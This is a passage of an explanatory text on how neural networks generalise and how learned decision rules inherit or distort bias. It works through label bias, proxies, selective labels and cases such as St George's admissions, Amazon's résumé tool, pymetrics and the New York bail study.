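Something similar happens in real networks. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of its random starting weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent and small steps, every version exceeded 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with small starting weights to 58.6% with large ones. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap.

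Other procedures mostly removed it. With Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, the spread was 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent, which used larger steps, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images, test accuracy was 94.2% and the spread vanished. None of these differences could be seen in the training score. They came from the whole procedure, including its step size and penalty, so crediting gradient descent alone would be misleading.

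### Bias from the architecture

Another explanation, the "volume hypothesis", places less importance on the optimiser. It proposes that most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, so almost any method of finding one would work. The natural test is to guess weights at random until a guess fits every example, then compare the result with that of gradient descent, but this would take far too long with more than a few dozen examples.

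Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) avoided this problem by using a random walk from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They applied it to three small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. With 30 training examples, a typical perfectly fitting setting of the basic network classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for settings found by gradient descent. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

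As the number of examples grew, the advantage of gradient descent over random guessing shrank from between 21 and 30 percentage points to between 5 and 14 across all three networks and both datasets. There was an exception along the way, as one network's gap on digits grew between 300 and 600 examples. The overall trend helps reconcile earlier studies, since those that found random guessing clearly worse had used very few examples. It is unknown whether the trend continues for large networks with ordinary weights.

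How well guessing the weights works also depends on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of matrices stands in for a network's layers. They proved that guessing gets worse as the layers become wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. In a version of the model with suitably normalised weights, guessing improves as the number of layers grows, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments, so it is clearly needed in some cases.

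The most general result for random guessing is a proof by Madhow and Wang (2026) in *Deep lifts*. They consider what they call the dumbest possible optimiser, which picks a weight setting uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. They assume that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, can closely approximate the true relationship. The network being trained is larger, with width W and depth D.

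The large network can contain the small one. In each layer, w units perform the small network's computations, and strongly negative offsets keep the remaining units at zero. A unit that outputs zero has no effect on the next layer, so its outgoing weights can have any value. Only about w × W of the W × W weights per layer have to stay close to particular values. The small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of settings of the large one. Settings that produce wrong rules may occupy even more volume at first, but each new example eliminates some of them. A rule that is wrong on a share t of cases matches all n examples with probability of only about exp(−tn).

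Once the examples have eliminated enough bad settings, a random choice among the survivors is probably good. With high probability, the share of new cases it gets wrong is at most of the order of

w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a hidden one 10 wide and 3 deep, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound gets worse as W grows, which agrees with the finding of Alexander and colleagues that width hurts random guessing.

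Madhow and Wang extend the proof to training sets with some corrupted labels. If a constant share of the labels is corrupted, their upper bound on the error no longer shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. They acknowledge that nobody could run their learning rule. The rule is useful because it adds no bias of its own, so whatever makes it generalise must come from the architecture and the problem.

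### Universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues look for a bias that would suit any problem. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s that combines the predictions of every possible computer program. A program L bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count more at first. Programs that predict well gain weight as data arrive.

The mixture gives any sequence of data at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that an L-bit program gives it, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most L bits. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence well, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more over the whole sequence, even if it is a billion symbols long.

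No computer can carry out this calculation, because it covers all programs, including those that never finish. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length on a computer that already has access to everything the predictor's builder knows. They prove that a rival predictor can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the builder lacked.

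This guarantees that no method one could actually have used would have done better, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The evidence that neural networks approximate universal induction is still preliminary. It includes experiments in which networks learned to imitate the method from data that random programs generated.

### The dispute over simplicity

Most of these accounts claim that training tends to find a simple rule among those that fit the data, and that simple rules generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues (August 2026) dispute the claim that simple rules generalise. Classical theory has a theorem connecting low capacity to a small generalisation gap, but it applies to families of rules. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual rules, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues find no comparable theorem for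 any of these. They argue that the newer explanations appeal to "simplicity" where the classical theory had a proof.

Part of the trouble is that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A rule that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Preferring rules that are simple in a given language therefore means assuming that such rules are more likely to be right, which may be true for some kinds of data and false for others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a finding by Teney and colleagues that the bias of a standard type of network is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

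They consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which is hard to defend in general. The second is to suppose that people create simple patterns in datasets through the way they collect and classify things. The third and most modest is to study one field at a time, as some philosophers have done for photographs, whose statistical structure seems to suit deep networks.

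*Deep lifts*, which appeared two months later, does prove a link between a kind of simplicity and generalisation. But the proof assumes that a small network can approximate the true relationship, and the no-free-lunch count shows that most conceivable relationships have no such approximation. The theorem explains why an oversized network need not do much harm when a small one would suffice. It doesn't explain why a small one so often suffices, which is a question about the world and the data, so a narrower form of the objection stands. Ebtekar and colleagues make the related point that past success can't justify a preference for simple rules, because inferring from past to future problems already requires an inductive bias.

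The classical guarantee and its newer counterparts, like a good test score, cover only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. Madhow and Wang measure errors on the distribution that supplied the training inputs, and Zhang and colleagues tested their networks on images from the same collection as the training images. Only the bound for universal induction needs no such assumption, and it does not limit the number of errors. If the courier takes over a second depot with different customers and routes, the guarantee based on 3,500 records from the first depot does not apply there. The simplest rule that fits those records, "late if going abroad", may have worked only because every foreign parcel from the first depot went with the same slow airline.

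## Labels that record past decisions, and the prejudice in them

The guarantees of learning theory concern how well a rule predicts new labels, however those labels came about. The courier's labels are measurements, since a parcel either arrived late or didn't. In hiring and admissions, the label is often a decision that one person made about another. A widely repeated argument holds that a rule trained on such labels inherits the prejudice of the people who made the decisions:

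1. Training reproduces the pattern of the labels.
2. The labels are past human decisions.
3. Those decisions were prejudiced.
4. Therefore the learned rule is prejudiced.

The mathematics supports the claim about training, with two qualifications. The first is that training fits the average label for each kind of input, so the rule learns prejudice only if it favours one group overall. In the toy hiring record, the firm invited 60% of group A and 40% of an equally qualified group B. If half of its managers had favoured A by that margin and the other half had favoured B, every manager would have discriminated, but the average would have been 50% for both groups and the rule would treat them alike.

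The inputs must also contain some information about group membership. If nothing in the files distinguished A from B, the rule would score every applicant 0.5, and the managers' prejudice would look like random noise in the labels.

Whether the labels are human decisions, and whether those decisions were prejudiced, are factual questions whose answers vary by case. The conclusion also needs clarifying, because people call a rule "biased" or "prejudiced" for at least three different reasons.

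### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. Scores of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B have no bias of this kind, because they match the firm's invitation rates in the hiring record.

When critics of automated hiring call a rule biased, they often mean that it accurately repeats unjust decisions. The scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are biased in this sense because they match the managers' prejudiced decisions. Testing the rule on examples held out of training doesn't reveal this bias, because the same managers labeled those examples, so a rule that copies their prejudice more closely gets a better test score.

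"Bias" can also mean an unequal effect, where a procedure selects one group at a higher rate than another for any reason, even without a measurement error or an unjust decision. A fire service that tests whether recruits can carry a heavy casualty will probably pass more men than women, even if it measures every attempt correctly. Whether the service should use that test depends on what the job demands, not on the pass rates alone.

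### St George's Hospital Medical School

One early case fits the argument especially well. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of the assessors of its applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone. About 70% of the rest received an offer, so the first screening decided the outcome for most applicants.

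Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made these choices and wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applications. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the school modified the program until its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

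People wrote the program's rules and adjusted its weights by hand, so it was a precursor of machine learning rather than an example of it. Like training, though, the adjustments aimed at agreement with past decisions. Buckley (2016), in *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*, later described the program as "trained" on earlier admissions, but the 1988 editorial describes a program that staff wrote and then modified. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin later used a true machine-learning system, GRADE, which was trained on past admissions and in use from 2013 to 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Automated admissions screening systems*.

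The national application form that St George's received did not ask about race. The program therefore classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. Surname and place of birth served as proxies for race. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about another variable.

In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When Evans changed the entries to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Low scores were better, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first version of the candidate and reject the second. Franglen came in, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied that it used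 to be worse.

The test isolates the effect of sex and ethnicity because everything else about the candidate stayed the same. Its result also agrees with the findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school. IEEE Spectrum reports that the commission found an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost 3 points on average. Together these make up the 18-point difference on Evans's screen.

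Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the commission. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school offered places to three people it had rejected.

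Did the program copy the panel's prejudice, or did it add its own? *A Blot on the Profession* concludes that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, and a spokesperson for the commission, whom Buckley quotes, took the same view. The 90–95% figure alone can't establish this. Sixty applicants are only 3% of 2,000. If the number of interviews was fixed, those 60 refusals would have given interviews to 60 other people, so the discrimination changed the outcome for at most 6% of applicants. A perfectly fair panel could therefore have agreed with the discriminatory program on 94% of applications. (This treats the figure as the share of matching decisions, as IEEE Spectrum does, although the editorial calls it a correlation.)

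The origin of the weights is better evidence. When an internal review questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen told the reviewers that he had derived them from data on earlier admissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Skewed selection needs rethink*, a study with several other British medical schools found that ethnic-minority applicants were less likely to be accepted than white applicants with equivalent grades, by a factor of 1.46. The applicant's surname was the best predictor, rather than ethnic origin as such, so human selectors may have relied on the same proxy as the program.

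St George's was probably not unusually prejudiced. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Its discrimination was easier to prove because the program contained explicit weights that investigators could examine. Yet those weights led to no action for years. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

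The program made the first screening consistent, as Franglen wanted. The results no longer varied because assessors disagreed with one another or changed their minds over the years. But the program removed only these accidental differences, and it now applied the penalty for a non-European name to every applicant who had one.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool was fully a machine learning system, but much less is publicly known about its labels. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool rated candidates from one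 to five stars.

By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. It gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing a programming language, had little effect. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised a candidate's rating.

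Dastin attributes the problem to the training data, ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, which Goodman wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes the stronger claim that "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed" when a tool looks for résumés resembling those in its training data.

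A majority of men in the training data would not produce this result by itself. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and Amazon had hired 10% of each. If the label was "hired", the word "women's" would tell a model nothing about it, so training would have no reason to give the word a negative weight. Two other arrangements would supply a reason:

- Amazon could have hired women at a lower rate, for example 5% of women and 10% of men. The labels would then record a difference in how often the company hired each group, and this is the case that the inheritance argument describes.
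- The training procedure could have used past applicants as positive examples and résumés from elsewhere as negative ones. If 10% of the applicants and 40% of the comparison group were women, "women's" would count against a candidate even if Amazon had treated every applicant fairly.

Dastin's report does not specify the label, so we can't tell from it which of these happened. The reporting establishes that the tool disadvantaged women, but it is much weaker evidence that the models had accurately learned prejudiced decisions, even though people often cite the tool as the standard example of inherited prejudice. The tool also made serious errors of the ordinary kind, often recommending unqualified people, and its results were almost random by the time Amazon ended the project.

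Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

### The four-fifths rule

The largest study of hiring algorithms in actual use measures unequal effects, for which American employment law has a rough numerical test. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a procedure selects. Dividing it by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio:

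impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is large enough to matter in practice. The difference must also be too large to put down to chance. To test this, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p the selection rate for both groups together. Then

z = (difference between the two rates) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

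A value of at least 1.96 would occur less than about 5% of the time if the procedure selected both groups at the same underlying rate. A procedure that meets both conditions has an "adverse impact". An adverse impact can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't make the procedure illegal, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires the procedure.

The result depends on which decisions go into the calculation. Suppose one company screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, with 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each.

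| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Finance | 35% | 55% | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Both together | 52.5% | 57.5% | 0.91 | 1.0 |

The finance job has an adverse impact on Black applicants, but the combined figures pass easily because the warehouse job offsets it. Pooling can also create a gap that is absent from the separate decisions. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men who applied for graduate study and 35% of women. As *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts, women had generally applied to departments with lower admission rates, and a comparison that accounted for department showed a small bias in favour of women. A gap in past decisions therefore does not by itself show prejudice.

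The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule date from 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

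### Game-based screening at pymetrics

The company pymetrics screens job applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

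For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier on how people played the games. The positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the company's database. The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. The study treats the remaining 41.8% as effectively rejected, since employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look further at them.

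Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90, so the pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule, as they had in an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. But with so many applications, the difference between Black and white applicants can't be chance.

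The results by position are quite different. Of 772 positions with enough data to test, 82 (10.62%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions attracted many applications, so 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants went to them. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded. Differences between men and women were much rarer; 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact on women.

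Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large differences by chance, so the figures above include a correction. Without it, 136 positions would have counted as having an adverse impact on Black applicants.

The training examples could have caused these gaps. The label distinguished people who held the job from a random comparison group, not accepted applicants from rejected ones, and who holds a job depends on who applied, whom the employer hired and who stayed. Suppose that 40 of 50 employees belong to group A and 10 to group B, while a comparison group of 50 people is evenly split. The share of examples with a positive label is then 40/65, or 0.62, for A and 10/35, or 0.29, for B. A classifier that could infer group membership from the games would therefore favour A, even if B had few employees only because few of its members had applied.

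But the study does not show that this happened. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and they had no independent measure of applicants' abilities or of how well the scores predicted performance at work. The gaps could have come from the choice of employees, the games, or differences between the people in the training data and later applicants. The gaps remained even though the company had tried to remove group differences from each model before using it.

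Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by members of the team, goes further and states that these tools "increase racial bias". Supporting that claim would require knowing how the same employers would have screened the same applicants without the tool, and the paper makes no such comparison. It does cite an experiment in which 7% of positions discriminated against distinctively Black names, but that experiment compared the treatment of similar fictitious applications with different names, while the pymetrics figures compare selection rates among real applicants who may differ in other ways.

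The study also found that rejections clustered on the same people. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. The clustering arose partly because an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and models that weigh those results similarly will reject the same people. When human assessors differ in their prejudices, an applicant whom one turns away may do better with another. This is less likely when the scores come from a shared source, whether the reason for rejection is prejudice, chance or a real lack of skill.

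### Why deleting the group column fails

Neither the St George's form nor the pymetrics games recorded race. Leaving race out prevents a rule from discriminating only if the remaining inputs carry no information about group membership.

The toy hiring record shows what happens when they do, if it also lists the school each applicant attended. Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 90% went to North School and the rest to South School. In group B, 10% went to North and 90% to South. The schools are equally good, and the managers paid no attention to them.

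| | North School | South School |
|---|---|---|
| A applicants | 900 | 100 |
| B applicants | 100 | 900 |
| A applicants invited (60%) | 540 | 60 |
| B applicants invited (40%) | 40 | 360 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 0.58 | 0.42 |

With the group column removed and the school as the only input, the best-fitting rule scores North applicants 0.58 and South applicants 0.42. The average score is 0.564 for A and 0.436 for B, so the gap between the groups falls from 20 percentage points to about 13. But inviting everyone who scores above 0.5 means inviting all the North applicants and none of the South applicants, which is 90% of A and 10% of B. That 80-point gap is smaller than the 100-point gap the rule would produce with the group column, but four times the gap in the managers' decisions.

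The rule now penalises people for attending South School, including the 100 A applicants who went there, and benefits the 100 B applicants from North School. Proxies typically affect everyone who has the relevant feature, whatever their group. Two applicants from the same school always get the same score, so the rule satisfies one common idea of equal treatment while producing a large difference between the groups.

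Deletion works better when the proxies are weak. If 55% of A and 45% of B attended North School, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.49, and the cut-off would leave a gap of only 10 points. But weak proxies can add up. Suppose three otherwise unrelated facts each apply to 70% of A and 30% of B. An applicant to whom all three apply belongs to A with probability

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

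A flexible rule can use such combinations even when no single column looks suspicious. Amazon's engineers edited their programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the other terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Among about 50,000 terms, many verbs, hobbies and employers could each carry a little information about gender. Removing every such term would also remove much of the résumés' information about skill.

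Proxies also limit what a test like Collier's can detect. In the school example, changing only an applicant's group leaves the score unchanged because group is not an input, but the impact ratio of 0.11 (10% divided by 90%) reveals the problem. Comparing selection rates, however, can flag a gap that has another explanation, as the Berkeley figures show. A rule can pass either test and fail the other, because changing one candidate's details tests whether the rule uses those details directly, while comparing rates tests for an unequal effect.

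Comparing rates requires a record of each applicant's group. After the St George's inquiry, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. As *A Blot on the Profession* pointed out, the share of minority students at a school means little without knowing their share among its applicants. Missing data also limited the pymetrics study, in which about 62% of applicants had not reported belonging to one of the four racial groups it examined. As a result, Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

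## Stand-in labels, missing outcomes and under-represented groups

St George's program imitated assessors whose judgments were prejudiced. Data can also distort a rule even when every label is accurate. A hospital's bills may be correct and still be a poor measure of how ill its patients are. A bank knows which borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned away would have. A collection of photographs can have accurate captions but contain few people with dark skin.

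### Health costs as a stand-in for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. No database records medical need directly, so developers have to train the software on a stand-in. This can cause label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded label and the quantity the developers wanted to predict.

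*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products, using its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it.

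Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. At the median score, these averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty in reaching care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the problem was the gap between cost and need.

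To estimate how many Black patients lost places, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper presents this as the effect of remedying the disparity, but the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was trying to predict, which no software could have known in advance.

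A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different label could achieve. The team trained three new rules, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each rule scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
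| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of cost less accurate. Doctors' discretion had made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. This reduced by 84% the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score.

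A count of chronic conditions is a stand-in too, since a doctor must diagnose a condition before it enters the record. Such stand-ins are common in medicine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) assessed four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict the use of care, which depends on insurance, local hospitals and willingness to seek treatment as well as on need.

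### When an extra predictor makes a rule worse

Developers often give a rule every input they have, expecting useful inputs to improve it and useless ones to do little harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this reasoning can fail when the label is biased.

For example, suppose a court wants to predict who will commit an offence but has records only of arrests. Two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each. In both, 500 residents offend every year and 500 never do. Each year the police arrest 80% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. After one year, these are the residents with no arrest on their record:

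| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest | 600 | 900 |
| Offenders among them | 100 (16.7%) | 400 (44.4%) |
| Arrests among them the next year | 80 (13.3%) | 80 (8.9%) |

A rule trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, gives these residents a score of 0.133 in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 0.089 in the other. The higher score goes to the people who are much less likely to offend. A clean record in the heavily policed neighbourhood is good evidence of innocence, because the police would probably have caught an offender already. Without neighbourhood as an input, the rule gives everyone with a clean record the same score, 0.107.

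Adding the neighbourhood lowers the average squared loss on arrests from 0.0953 to 0.0948, but raises it on offending from 0.274 to 0.280. The rule that includes the neighbourhood would therefore score better on held-out arrest records, even though it is worse at the court's real task.

The general condition concerns a true outcome Y, a recorded label Y′, the existing inputs X and an extra input Z. When a rule trained on Y′ gains Z as an input, its average squared error on Y changes by

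average Var(prediction | X) − 2 × average Cov(prediction, Y | X)

where "prediction" means the prediction with Z included. The variance term is never negative, so Z can help only if the predictions move with Y strongly enough to outweigh it. If they move against Y, or are unrelated to it, Z makes the rule worse. When the prediction is linear in Z, this happens if, among cases with the same X, Z is on average correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

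The court can calculate how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but not how it relates to offending, which it doesn't observe. Whether to include the neighbourhood therefore depends on an assumption about how arrests come about. If the recorded label differed from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice to include more information would hold.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a public version of the health-cost data, which contains synthetic values that imitate the original records. They trained one rule to predict cost from 150 inputs, and another from the 128 that remained after they removed past costs and demographic details. The rule with fewer inputs identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, whatever the size of the programme. It also enrolled more Black patients.

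### Selective labels

Sometimes the label measures the right thing but is missing for many people. This is called the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never observe whether applicants they refused would have repaid. Earlier decisions determine whose outcomes enter the data, and those decisions may have been made for good reasons that nobody recorded. Testing on held-out examples does not help, because they come from the same selected group.

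The problem also arises in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It recommends ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it relies on experts' estimates of what would have happened, which are imperfect but cover the patients an ordinary test leaves out.

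### The New York bail study

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The best-known study of this decision, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants in the main sample, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained decision trees on released defendants to predict failure to appear, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

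Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the rule ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. This alone does not prove that the judges made mistakes, since they might have been reluctant to jail anyone. The team also could not simply compare released and jailed defendants with similar files. Judges see things that the files leave out, such as a defendant's demeanour, so the people they jailed may have been riskier than their files suggest.

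Kleinberg and colleagues handled the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The next fifth jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear.

The team then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known, and calculated the effect of jailing more of them in order of predicted risk. Jailing an additional 2.8% of defendants this way would have matched the stricter judges' reduction in failures to appear. Those judges had jailed an additional 6.6%, and jailing that many in order of predicted risk would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%.

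A more ambitious simulation re-ranked all defendants and so released some people whom judges had jailed. The team estimated their missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. In the version Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, the rule could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The 2017 version also tested the extreme assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear if released. About 58% of the first gain and 44% of the second remained. These results are strong evidence that the rule ranks defendants better than judges do, but the simulations assume that judges would follow its recommendations.

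The study also reports that the rule could reduce racial disparities, but only with an extra constraint. Without one, Black and Hispanic people made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the judges' decisions. When the team capped that share at the groups' share of all defendants, failures to appear fell by 23.0% instead of 24.7%, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study.

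In another test, the team trained a rule to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it still did better than the judges. The stricter judges jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. Using the rule to jail the same number would have reduced them by 13.4%. Judges' decisions seem to vary for reasons that have little to do with risk, and training averages out much of that variation.

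### How training can reverse a prejudice

Missing outcomes can also reverse a prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a rule trained on outcomes can favour a group more when the people who selected the examples were more prejudiced against that group.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, all with identical files. Managers also interview everyone, but nobody records how the interviews went. The two groups are equally able:

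- 200 applicants in each group give an excellent interview, and 90% of these would do well in the job.
- 300 give a good interview, and 70% would do well.
- 500 give a poor interview, and 30% would do well.

In each group, 54% would do well. The managers hire A applicants whose interview was good or excellent, but they hire B applicants only if it was excellent. Of the 500 people they hire from A, 390 (78%) do well, compared with 180 (90%) of the 200 they hire from B. The scores a rule learns to give depend on the label and on which applicants are in the training data.

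| Label | Training examples | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well in the job | Hired applicants only | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| The firm hired the applicant | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hired and did well, with everyone else counted as 0 | All applicants | 0.39 | 0.18 |

A rule trained on job performance favours B, because the managers hired only B's strongest candidates. If the managers had held both groups to the same standard, both scores would have been 0.78. A rule trained on the hiring decisions copies the managers' preference for A, and so does a rule that counts rejected applicants as failures, a practice that Rambachan and Roth say is common in certain medical applications.

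Their theorem compares more and less prejudiced decision-makers. It doesn't guarantee that the disadvantaged group will get the higher scores. That happens here because the groups are otherwise the same. The scores are also inaccurate. Both are well above the true rate of 54%, and B's is further off. If the firm relied on B's score of 0.90 and hired every B applicant, only 54% of them would do well.

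The reversal depends on four conditions. First, managers must know something useful that isn't in the file, because otherwise holding B to a higher standard would not produce better hires among applicants with identical files. Second, their prejudice must lead them to apply a stricter standard. Third, the measure of job performance must be fair. If prejudiced supervisors rated the hired employees, label bias could push the scores back the other way. Fourth, the group must be an input or be predictable from the other inputs. When it is only partly predictable, removing the group column can change the direction of the effect.

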